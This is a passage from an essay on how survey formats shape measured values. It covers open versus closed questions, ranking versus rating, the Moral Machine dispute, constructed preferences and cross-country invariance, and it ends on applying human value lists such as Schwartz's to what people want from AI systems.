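The format also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the two later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but their open answers showed no clear pattern. Survey analysts often distrust raw percentages but assume that comparisons between groups hold in any format. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable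 in Survey Analysis*, had already warned that the choice between open and closed questions may change how answers correlate with education.

Schuman and Presser also tested the question about what children should learn. Far more people chose thinking for oneself from the list of five than named it without a list. Part of the gap may come from coding, since an analyst has to decide whether an answer such as "common sense" counts as thinking for oneself. But the open answers closely resembled those that mothers had given some 35 years earlier, when the researcher Duvall asked them to name five things a good child does. Obeying and respecting parents was among the mothers' most frequent answers.

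### Why "other" does not repair a list

Adding an "other" option may not make up for an incomplete list. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in experiments published in 1987. In one, they listed answers that people rarely volunteer and told respondents they could name something else, but most still chose from the list. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) describes another of their studies, in which many people chose the invention of the computer as an important social change when it was on a list, but few mentioned it otherwise.

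The options change the answers partly because people use them to work out what the question means. Someone who sees a list of job features made up of income, security, hours, promotion and accomplishment may conclude that the researcher isn't interested in her noisy office. She could write it under "other", but it no longer seems like the right kind of answer.

Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling one. A person only has to read "advancement" on a card and agree with it, but to write "pleasant colleagues" under "other", she has to think of it, judge it better than the printed options and put it into words. Many people stop at the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call "satisficing".

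Even with an "other" option, people have to think of an unlisted value and write it in, which takes more effort than choosing a listed one. If 59% of people choose accomplishment and 1% write in enjoyable work, the figures don't show how many people care about each. Researchers can still use the written answers to improve the next version of the list, since a value that several people bother to write in probably belongs there. If nobody writes anything, that is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

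The order of the options seems to matter much less than which options are included. When Kalton and colleagues varied the order in which interviewers read out the answers to four simple questions, an option gained only about two percentage points from being read first.

### What people forget to mention

Open questions have the opposite problem, since people may not think of everything that matters to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, such as "availability of electives", and ticked those relevant to them. Finally, they matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had recognised but not thought of themselves.

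| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives ticked | Thought of unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The last three columns are averages per student. In each study, the students had missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant.

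The missing objectives were often important. Of the executives, 35% failed to list the objective they later ranked first, and 79% missed at least one of their top five. They ranked the objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. In the internship study, students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average and the ones they had only recognised at 6.8.

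Laziness doesn't seem to explain why students listed few objectives. The internship students were making the decision at the time, had a week to think about it, got a reminder and could consult other people. If students with short lists had made less effort, one would expect them to recognise more objectives later, but in the first study they did not.

The master list may have given the students new objectives instead of reminding them of ones they already had. Bond and colleagues partly checked for this by adding to the internship ratings an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't calling everything important. But it was a single item, and probably a less tempting one than objectives drawn partly from the students' own answers. On the other hand, the students matched their answers to the master list rather generously,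 which makes their own lists look more complete than they were. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts".

Objectives for choosing an internship are also narrower than values, and people may find it easier to remember that they care about freedom than that they want a structured training programme. But if people forget values at a similar rate, open surveys will seriously underestimate how many people hold each one. The students thought of about 46% of their relevant objectives unaided. If 40% of a population cared about privacy, and each of those people had a 46% chance of thinking of it, only about 18% would name it.

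Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of prompting people to list more of their objectives. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories to think about, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people not considering the full range of objectives, and not thinking deeply enough to name them all within the range they do consider. Category names presumably help with the first problem, but a researcher who supplies them partly returns to a fixed list.

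Geer (1988), *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions. This eases the worry that open questions measure how articulate people are. A later experiment, Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. This is compatible with the business students' results, because the things people name can be important to them even if they leave out others that matter nearly as much.

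### Why neither format can be used to mark the other

If one format is treated as the truth, any difference between the two counts as an error in the other. Taking the open answers as correct, for example, means that Schuman and Presser's card greatly exaggerated the appeal of promotion. The business students forgot half of what they wanted if the ticks on a master list are correct.

Kalton and Schuman explain why comparing two question formats can show that answers depend on the format, but usually not which format is better. If a survey asks people for their hourly pay, a researcher can in principle check their answers against the employer's records, but there are no such records of what people value.

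Researchers can test a question by checking whether the answers relate to other things as a theory predicts. But if they don't, the theory may be wrong rather than the question. Schuman and Presser had some indirect evidence of this kind that a well-constructed list sometimes classifies people better than their own words do. This is plausible, because two people with the same priorities may happen to mention different ones. Schaeffer and Presser note that comparisons of checklists and open questions often don't show which is best, or even make clear what "best" means.

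Only an open question can reveal a value that a list has missed, but once someone has named it, a list is the better way to find out how many other people recognise it as their own. It makes sense to start with open questions and build a list from the answers, as long as the researcher doesn't discard too many of them. The list of 13 qualities in the 1980 survey started out this way. The sociologist Melvin Kohn took 17 qualities from Duvall's open answers, then dropped several that people rarely chose and reworded others.

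### Ranking, rating and picking a few

The way people have to answer can change the results even when the options are identical. In the 1980 survey, 655 parents chose the three most desirable of the 13 qualities, the best of those three, the three least important and the least important of all. Another 318 parents rated each quality separately on a five-point scale.

The two groups put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first in both groups, and "acting like a child should" came last. A researcher who only wants to know what parents value most on average could use either method.

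Parents' rankings and ratings implied very different relationships between the values. When parents ranked the qualities, self-direction (good judgement, responsibility, curiosity) and conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) appeared as opposite ends of one dimension. When they rated the qualities, the two were separate factors with a positive correlation of 0.68, so parents who valued one also tended to value the other. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick concluded in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985) that the two methods yield the same order of preferences for a sample but different underlying structures.

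Part of the difference is built into the methods. As with the Spanish value words, the total of k values that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at r on average has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. A person's ranks always add up to the same total, so this variance must be zero, which gives

r = −1/(k − 1)

When people rank 13 values, the average correlation between the values has to be −0.08, and with five values it has to be −0.25. People who ranked five values at random would therefore seem to treat them as conflicting, and the apparent conflict gets stronger as the list gets shorter. Schwartz's correction for each person's average rating has a similar effect, because each person's corrected ratings always add up to zero.

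Ratings are biased in the other direction. Some people rate more generously than others, which makes the values correlate positively with one another, as all 13 did in the 1980 survey. Neither method alone can show whether parents see obedience and independence as competing values.

*The Measurement of Values for Children* leans towards ranking. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion explained 44% of the variation between self-direction and conformity in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings. But Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, presented evidence that ratings are more valid. Ranking also takes about three times as long as rating, according to one estimate. An individual's order of values differs between the two methods more than a group's does, mainly because raters can give several values the same score.

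A whole group's ranking isn't always stable either. Pew asked people to tick every quality they considered important to teach children, then to choose up to three as the most important.

| Quality | Ticked as important | Among the most important |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible | 93% | 55% |
| Hard work | 89% | 42% |
| Independence | 77% | 18% |
| Curiosity | 59% | 8% |
| Religious faith | 53% | 30% |

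Religious faith came last of the 12 qualities in the first question but third in the second. More than half of those who ticked it put it among their top three, compared with about one in seven of those who ticked curiosity. A researcher who dropped the least popular item after the first question would have removed a value that nearly a third of respondents considered among the most important.

### When equal treatment is not an option

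The Moral Machine is a website that has asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. Each scenario has two possible outcomes, which can differ in several ways at once, such as the number, age and sex of the victims and whether they are crossing the road legally. The researchers behind it estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. In 2018 they reported several preferences, including sparing women over men, the young over the old, and people of high status over people of low status.

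The survey did not let people answer that a person's sex or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. One version made people choose which group a car should save, and the other also let them choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

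Some movement towards the new option was to be expected. Kalton and Schuman report that adding a middle option to opinion questions raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. But a shift to nearly 98% is much larger. This suggests that most people who saved women in the forced version had at most a slight preference, and wouldn't want a manufacturer to act on it.

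Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), from the Moral Machine team, replied that the wording had made equal treatment too attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and this one didn't. They pointed out that it could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

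Awad and colleagues also argued that users of the original site could express a wish for equality by ignoring a feature. If everyone ignored age, for example, its estimated effect would be zero. But the estimate would also be zero if half of the users always saved the young and half always saved the old, so it can't show whether the public wants equal treatment or is evenly divided.

Their best evidence is previously unpublished data from another part of the site. After 13 scenarios, users could adjust a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. Most users still favoured saving younger people, larger numbers and pedestrians who were crossing legally. The one clear reversal was on status, where users had tended to save higher-status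 people in the scenarios but mostly chose equality on the slider.

The sliders started at an estimate of each user's preferences from the 13 forced choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. For at least one feature, about two thirds of users left the slider where it was. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among those who moved it, so the starting point probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

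The two teams' data agree more than their articles suggest. When people can choose equal treatment for gender, fitness and status, it is the most common answer in both datasets. A carmaker that programmed its cars to follow the forced choices on these features would have gone against what most people said they wanted. The same can happen when people choose between two AI responses but would have preferred a third. The data still conflict on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment in the first study, while the slider users favoured the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that the methods may capture different parts of one stable set of preferences, or that people's preferences may be inconsistent and not yet settled.

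## Do people have settled values for a survey to find?

If people's preferences aren't settled yet, as Awad and colleagues suggested, even a questionnaire with no gaps could get poor answers. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views on how settled people's values are. At one end is the view that people have articulated values, meaning they already have an answer to any question about what matters to them. At the other is the view that they have a few basic values and must work out the rest when asked.

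Most people could say that they care about clean drinking water, but few have decided how much extra tax they would pay to keep fertiliser out of the groundwater in a county they have never visited. Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

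The two views call for different ways of asking. If people have articulated values, the researcher should word the question clearly, ask everyone in the same way and avoid influencing the answer. If people have only basic values, they will answer a neutral question asked once with whatever comes to mind first. The researcher would do better to explain what is at stake, ask the question in several ways and let people revise their answers. But that makes her partly responsible for their answers, and she may talk someone out of a view that was already settled.

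### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between two bets at a time and later to name a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning, and the other had a bigger prize. In an example given by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet was a 97% chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, and the riskier one was a 31% chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.85 and $3.93.

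Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. One student was given the same choice three times, and each time he chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He also priced each bet three times, putting the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. He told Sarah Lichtenstein in an interview afterwards that he was satisfied with his bids and choices. But if he would both buy and sell at those prices, someone could repeatedly take 100 points from him by selling him the riskier bet for 500, letting him swap it for the safer one and buying that back for 400.

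Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so a large prize leads to a high price. Someone who believes in articulated values could reply that the student prefers the safer bet and is just bad at naming prices. But a researcher who had collected only the prices would have concluded that the student prefers the riskier bet. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic draws on such reversals to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of revealing existing ones. But the bets in each pair were so close in value that a small bias was enough to reverse their order, so these experiments don't show that naming a price could reverse a strong preference.

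### Birds, deer permits and strawberries

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. The company hired a research institute to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of waterfowl in ponds of waste oil. The average amount was about the same whether the questionnaire said 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

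It is hard to see why a hundred times as many birds should be worth no more, even though someone may reasonably care less about each additional bird. People were probably deciding how much to give to a good cause, with little regard for the number of birds.

Exxon's lawyers could have used this result in court. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a later foreword that the company didn't influence the choice of topics or the research. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, notes that Desvousges and several others testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before a government panel reviewing the method. The panel took the problem seriously too, and judged a survey unreliable if its results respond implausibly little to the size of the damage. A statistically significant difference isn't enough to pass this test, because in a large enough sample an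 average of $51 for 200,000 birds could differ significantly from $50 for 2,000.

People seem to predict what they would pay more accurately for things they have bought before. Boyle describes earlier studies that compared people's stated amounts with actual cash sales. The stated amounts were off by 25%, 33% and 0% in three experiments with deer-hunting permits, and a study of strawberries found no significant difference. These few tests suggest that a person can have articulated values about some things, such as strawberries, which shoppers have practice valuing, and not about unfamiliar purchases, such as saving the lives of ducks.

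### What the previous question changes

*Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes experiments in which pollsters changed only the order of the questions. When they asked Americans about a year of compulsory national service for young men before asking about young women, 43.4% strongly favoured it for men, but only 33.1% did when the question about women came first. The question about women probably made people think about treating the sexes equally, and the effect came mostly or entirely from those who opposed service for women. These people may have had firm views about both service and fairness, but applied their views about fairness only when reminded of them.

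The effect of an earlier question can depend on how people answer it. In one survey, some respondents heard six complaints, such as that "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer", before being asked how much confidence they had in major companies. Among those who agreed with that complaint, hearing the six first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 22.6% to 11.9%. Among those who disagreed, it made almost no difference. The largest drop, from 33.0% to 10.1%, was among people who agreed with exactly three of the six. Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no firm view and were easier to sway. He found little support for this when he checked, and called the explanation plausible but unproven.

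Sometimes an earlier question changes the meaning of a later one. Among people who accepted abortion in cases of birth defects, 69.2% also accepted it for a woman who simply wants no more children. The figure fell to 56.1% when the question about birth defects came first. Smith suggests that asking about birth defects first may have made it clear that the other question excluded special circumstances. If so, people held the same views in both versions but understood that question differently.

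### Values that people hold without reasons

People could be unsure about bets, birds and national service and still have firm values, because these topics are more specific than a value such as equality. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested values themselves. They proposed that values are truisms, meaning beliefs that most people share and rarely question. If so, people have had little need to work out arguments for them.

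In the first of three experiments by Maio and Olson, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how they rated those values. In the second, ratings changed only when the researchers hadn't given people arguments for the values. Maio and Olson concluded that people usually lack such arguments, since going over reasons they already had shouldn't have changed their ratings.

The new ratings weren't clearly better. In the third experiment, they predicted people's related attitudes less well than the original ratings did, though only among people who tend to adapt their behaviour to the situation. This casts doubt on the hope that unaided reflection will bring out what people really value. But people can hold a value firmly without having reasons ready. Many would struggle to explain why honesty matters and would still refuse to lie to a friend.

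### Why ratings can be stable when choices are not

There is also good evidence that people's broad priorities are more than answers made up on the spot. When Hollen retested students, the values they had ranked highest and lowest moved less than those in the middle. Values also change in an orderly way over longer periods. When one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle tend to become slightly more important too, while conflicting values tend to become less important. People whose lives have changed more also tend to show larger changes in their values.

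Values are also related to what people do. Bardi and Goodwin cite several reviews of how values guide attitudes and behaviour. The Cardiff students' ratings of Schwartz's values helped to predict what they said they did, which would be very unlikely if the ratings were random.

People with stable values can still make unstable choices because a specific decision usually involves several values. Values are also abstract, as Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) note in *Attitudes and Values*, so people have to judge how much each one matters in a given case.

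Suppose Anna rates benevolence 6 and security 5, and the council wants to open a homeless shelter on her street. She scores the shelter's benefit to other people at 5 out of 10 and its threat to her safety at 6. If she multiplies each score by her rating of the matching value, the case for the shelter is 6 × 5 = 30 and the case against is 5 × 6 = 30. The next day she rates the two values 5.8 and 5.1. Psychologists would call those ratings stable, but the case against the shelter is now stronger, by 30.6 to 29. If her ratings had stayed the same and a reassuring article had lowered her threat score from 6 to 5, the case for the shelter would have been stronger, by 30 to 25.

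How often she changes her mind depends on the size of the gap between the two options relative to its random day-to-day variation. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

| Average gap between the options | How often she gives her usual answer | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
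| 0 | 50% | 50% |

This may also be why the middle of a ranking is less stable than the ends, since values in the middle are often close in importance. But stable ratings don't show that people have thought their values through. Someone who has always heard that equality is important may give it the same high rating every year until a researcher asks her why.

### Asking the same moral question twenty times

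If close decisions are the unstable ones, people should change their minds mostly about cases they find hard. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Developers use choices like these to teach algorithms people's moral views, and almost always ask each person only once.

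In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependants they had, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards, and how overweight they were. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied the layout to make the repetition harder to notice.

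On three easy pairs, over 99% of all choices went to the same patient, so participants almost never changed their answers. On three contested pairs, they departed from their own most common answer 12 to 14% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent every time on all six pairs. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. The measure also overstates consistency somewhat, because someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would appear about 59% consistent.

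Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one contested pair, participants averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used those weights to calculate how close the two patients were by that person's own standards. On contested pairs, people were less consistent when the patients were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and consistency. This fits the explanation, but it is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices, so someone who wavered would tend to have a smaller gap.

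The team also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model of the same person was trained on one session, whereas the models of different people were trained on all of their sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from too little data.

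Other evidence suggests that individuals have lasting preferences of their own. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney choices collected over two weeks, reports that models of individuals predicted choices better than models of groups. If people had chosen at random, the individual models would have had little to learn.

The instability is still a problem for developers, because they learn little from easy cases about where a person draws the line and have to rely on hard ones, where her answers vary most. They could treat her as indifferent between the two patients, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients aren't indifferent. The team recommends repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were few and mostly American and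 had nothing at stake. Thirty of the original 82 also gave too few answers to be counted.

Researchers have since looked beyond a simple choice between two patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is a qualitative study of how people decide who should get a kidney, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes indecision in its comparison of AI systems with people. Both approaches make sense, because repeating a forced choice can show that someone wavers but not why.

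### When people refuse to trade

Researchers who ask people to name a price or make a choice usually assume that people would give up some of one thing for enough of another. Some people refuse such trades for certain values, which psychologists call protected values. For example, someone may say that no amount of money could justify destroying an ancient forest.

Two values can also be incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale for comparing them. Suppose Anna has to choose between careers as a judge and a cellist, and thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for judges would make that career the better one. If she still can't say which is better after the salary rises, they weren't equal. A survey that lets her answer only "better", "worse" or "equally good" has no accurate answer for her.

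Refusals make it hard to calculate an average. As Baron and Leshner explain, if some people say that a forest has infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If others say the same about human health, nobody can use the averages to choose between the two.

The analyst has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose 95 people would pay $20 each to protect a forest and five refuse to name a price because they consider the forest priceless. The average is $20 if she leaves the five out, $19 if she counts them as zero and $519 if she counts them as $10,000 each. The five people gave the same answer in every case, so the differences come entirely from her decision.

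Value inventories avoid this problem by not recording the refusals. Someone who would never betray a friend and someone who cares slightly more about loyalty than about money can both rank loyalty first, and on Schwartz's survey both could give it the top rating, 7. Boerstler and colleagues' model has a similar limit. It adds up the weighted features of each patient, so a large enough gain in years of life can always outweigh a criminal record, even for a participant who thinks it never should.

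People who refuse a trade-off don't always mean it literally. Someone who says that no benefit could justify risking a life may still drive to a restaurant. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes work on distinguishing merely difficult trade-offs, where help with the decision may be useful, from truly taboo ones, where researchers must respect a refusal. A single rating can't distinguish the two. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions are badly suited to ethical values about the environment, and considers indirect and narrative methods instead.

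### The same score in two countries

Even when people answer consistently, the same score can mean different things. Three of Schwartz's 40 portraits measure power, one about being rich and two about being in charge. A student who wants money and another who wants to give orders can therefore get the same power score.

Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, used answers from 395 German students to test whether the portraits measure ten distinct values. The ten-value model fitted badly. They attribute the poor fit to Schwartz's aim of covering as much of each value as possible, even with portraits that had little in common. They propose 15 narrower values instead, with separate ones for achieving goals and gaining recognition. Covering a value broadly can thus make its score harder to interpret.

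Comparing countries adds another difficulty. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works in the same way in different groups, so that people who hold a value equally strongly can be expected to give the same answers. Researchers test for it by treating each rating as

rating = a + b × value + error

where a is the rating they would expect from someone at the zero point of the value, and b is how much the rating rises when the value gets one unit stronger. Suppose a translator makes a portrait about obeying rules sound slightly more admirable in Polish than in German. If a is 1.5 in Poland and 1 in Germany, and b is 1 in both, a Pole and a German whose conformity is 3 will give ratings of 4.5 and 4. A researcher who compares the averages will wrongly conclude that Poles care more about rules.

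There are three levels of invariance, and each allows more comparisons.

| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which portraits belong to which value | The general structure of the values |
| Metric | Also b | How strongly values are related to other things |
| Scalar | Also a | Average scores |

Researchers tested Schwartz's questionnaire in this way with 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. With 40 portraits, all ten values reached the metric level, and all but stimulation reached a partial form of the scalar level, where a and b need to match for only some of the portraits. Researchers usually consider this enough to compare averages. With the 21-portrait version, only seven values reached the partial scalar level. A short questionnaire allows fewer mismatches, because a value with only two portraits needs both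 to match.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) examined a newer questionnaire for the 19 values in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, using answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. But reliability within each group isn't enough to compare averages across groups. The Polish portrait about rules could be perfectly reliable and still produce ratings half a point too high.

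Some researchers think invariance tests are a poor fit for studies of culture. If tradition means something different in Poland and Germany, they would rather study that difference than treat it as a fault in the questionnaire. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which country values tradition more.

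## Do value lists made for people fit AI systems?

Researchers also give Schwartz's questionnaires to language models, but comparing a model's score with a person's is even harder than comparing scores from Poland and Germany. Schwartz derived his value types from the requirements of human life. A language model doesn't eat or feel pain, so it is unclear what a high score for hedonism would mean, and there is little reason to assume in advance that the ten types describe a language model.

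This objection doesn't apply when researchers use the types to sort what people want from AI, because those people have human needs. It applies only partly when researchers use the types to describe the values an AI system's replies promote. For example, a reply can encourage a user to look after her health even though the system has no health of its own.

### What people ask of an AI system

In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries imagined telling an AI language model how to behave. They wrote two to five sentences about the traits it should always have and anything they didn't want from it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers with a list derived from Schwartz's theory. They had first let a language model build its own list as it read, but the categories became too broad or redundant as it read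 more answers.

ValueCompass has two types of value that Schwartz's theory lacks, usability and human-likeness. Even so, researchers who used this list had to add a code for wanting AI to act like a human and another for wanting it to seek a relationship with the user. They also changed three existing codes. They expanded pleasure to include humour, used "influential" to cover bias and attempts to sway users, and redefined social order as guardrails, the limits on what an AI system will discuss or do.

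| Code | Type | Want it | Mixed or unclear | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Usability | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, friendship, love | Benevolence | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Utility | Usability | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | Conformity | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people from harm | Security | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Human likeness | Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Social order (guardrails) | Security | 106 | 18 | 38 |
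| Influential | Achievement | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. Nobody asked for forgiveness, self-respect, inner harmony or meaning in life. The article's text lists nine values that nobody requested, but its table lists ten, including democracy, which the text omits.

In the codebook, inner harmony refers to an AI system being at peace with itself. Someone might want a system to help her find peace without wanting it to be at peace itself, so these zeros don't show that people have stopped caring about inner harmony. Some other codes instead describe what the system should promote. Health becomes advocating for health, and wealth becomes earning money for the system's developers.

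Usability and human-likeness account for 2,090 of the 4,161 requests in the table, so Schwartz's own ten types would have covered only about half of them. This calculation isn't in the article, and it depends heavily on where truthfulness is counted. The codebook puts it under usability. If it were under benevolence with honesty, only a third of the requests would fall outside Schwartz's types. The codebook separates the two because "honest" means being truthful in what one says and does, while "truthful" means relying on verifiable facts, so someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour is honest but not truthful.

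### One word and several demands

Most people who asked for truthfulness used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into more detail wanted different things. Some wanted the system to collect information from all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted it to cite reliable sources or follow the consensus of experts, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. The 49% includes all of these people, but an AI system that gave only the expert consensus on a disputed health question would please some of them and frustrate others.

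Gibbins and Walker found that people also interpret Rokeach's value words in several ways, so the problem isn't limited to AI. But the ambiguity makes the 49% much less useful to a developer, who has to decide what the system should do when experts and popular opinion disagree.

The coders had trouble with the answers too. A second coder independently coded a tenth of them, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

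κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa across the codes, a measure of how far coders agree beyond chance, was 0.49, which researchers usually call moderate. If two coders each marked a value in half of the answers, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agreed on about 75%. The coders differed most clearly on customisation and on "helpful, friendship, love". Small differences in the table, such as 334 requests for utility and 331 for politeness, therefore mean very little.

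A language model's codes matched the first coder's with a kappa of 0.55 on the same sample, slightly better than the second coder's codes did. But the first coder had seen the model's results before coding the full dataset, so this isn't good evidence that the model can replace a second coder.

Many answers also depended on the situation. People wanted formal language at work and a looser style in stories, or thought an AI system should sound human only if someone asked it to. Schwartz defines values as applying across situations, so many of these requests don't count as values under his definition. A theory of human values can reasonably leave them out, but a developer who did so would miss much of what people asked for.

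The respondents wrote an average of only about 40 words, so they probably mentioned what came to mind first. They may have left out things that AI systems already do well. Many still asked for politeness, which surprised Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale because most systems are already polite. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, but this comparison was exploratory, and the difference might not appear if people were asked about truthfulness directly.

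Respondents had also chatted with AI systems as part of PRISM. In a random sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 replies with factual claims, and 9 of these contained at least one error. Twice, a user picked the option with the most mistakes, which can happen even when someone sincerely wants the truth, because they may not recognise the errors.

### Adding types for AI

Usability and human-likeness also appear in an earlier extension of Schwartz's theory. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 articles about aligning AI and people, chosen from 34,213. They collected the values the articles studied and matched them to Schwartz's types. For values that didn't fit, they created a group called "desired values for AI tools", made up of usability and human-likeness. The extended list has 69 example values in 12 types.

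The new types are less coherent than Schwartz's, each of which has a motive behind it. Human-likeness includes transparency, although humans are often hard to read and people may want an AI system to be more transparent than a human. Usability, defined as competence in the eyes of the system's users, is close to Schwartz's achievement type, defined as competence by social standards. The new types do accommodate the leftover values, but almost any list can do that if researchers may add a category whenever a value doesn't fit.

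The classification also depends on who does it. Shen and colleagues put factuality under self-direction in their table but mention it alongside honesty under benevolence in their text. In the codebook for the PRISM answers, relying on facts comes under usability. A developer checking whether an AI system put benevolence above self-direction could get a different answer from each classification.

None of the 411 articles examined loyalty or protecting the environment, which Shen and colleagues consider important and neglected. PRISM respondents made only 2 requests for loyalty and 11 for protecting the environment. These values may matter less for AI, or people may not think to mention them. Someone who wants help planning a holiday may not bring up the environment, even if she cares about it and the system's advice will affect which flights she takes.

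### Asking about alignment without naming any values

Another approach is to ask users whether a system acts on what matters to them, whatever that is. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire for this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They took 1,429 items from existing questionnaires about topics such as teamwork and shared understanding, reworded them, and removed repetitive or irrelevant ones, leaving 274. They then used seven experts' relevance ratings to cut these to 106. About 600 people watched or read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a household robot, and rated it on those items. After factor analysis and a test on a new sample, 13 items remained.

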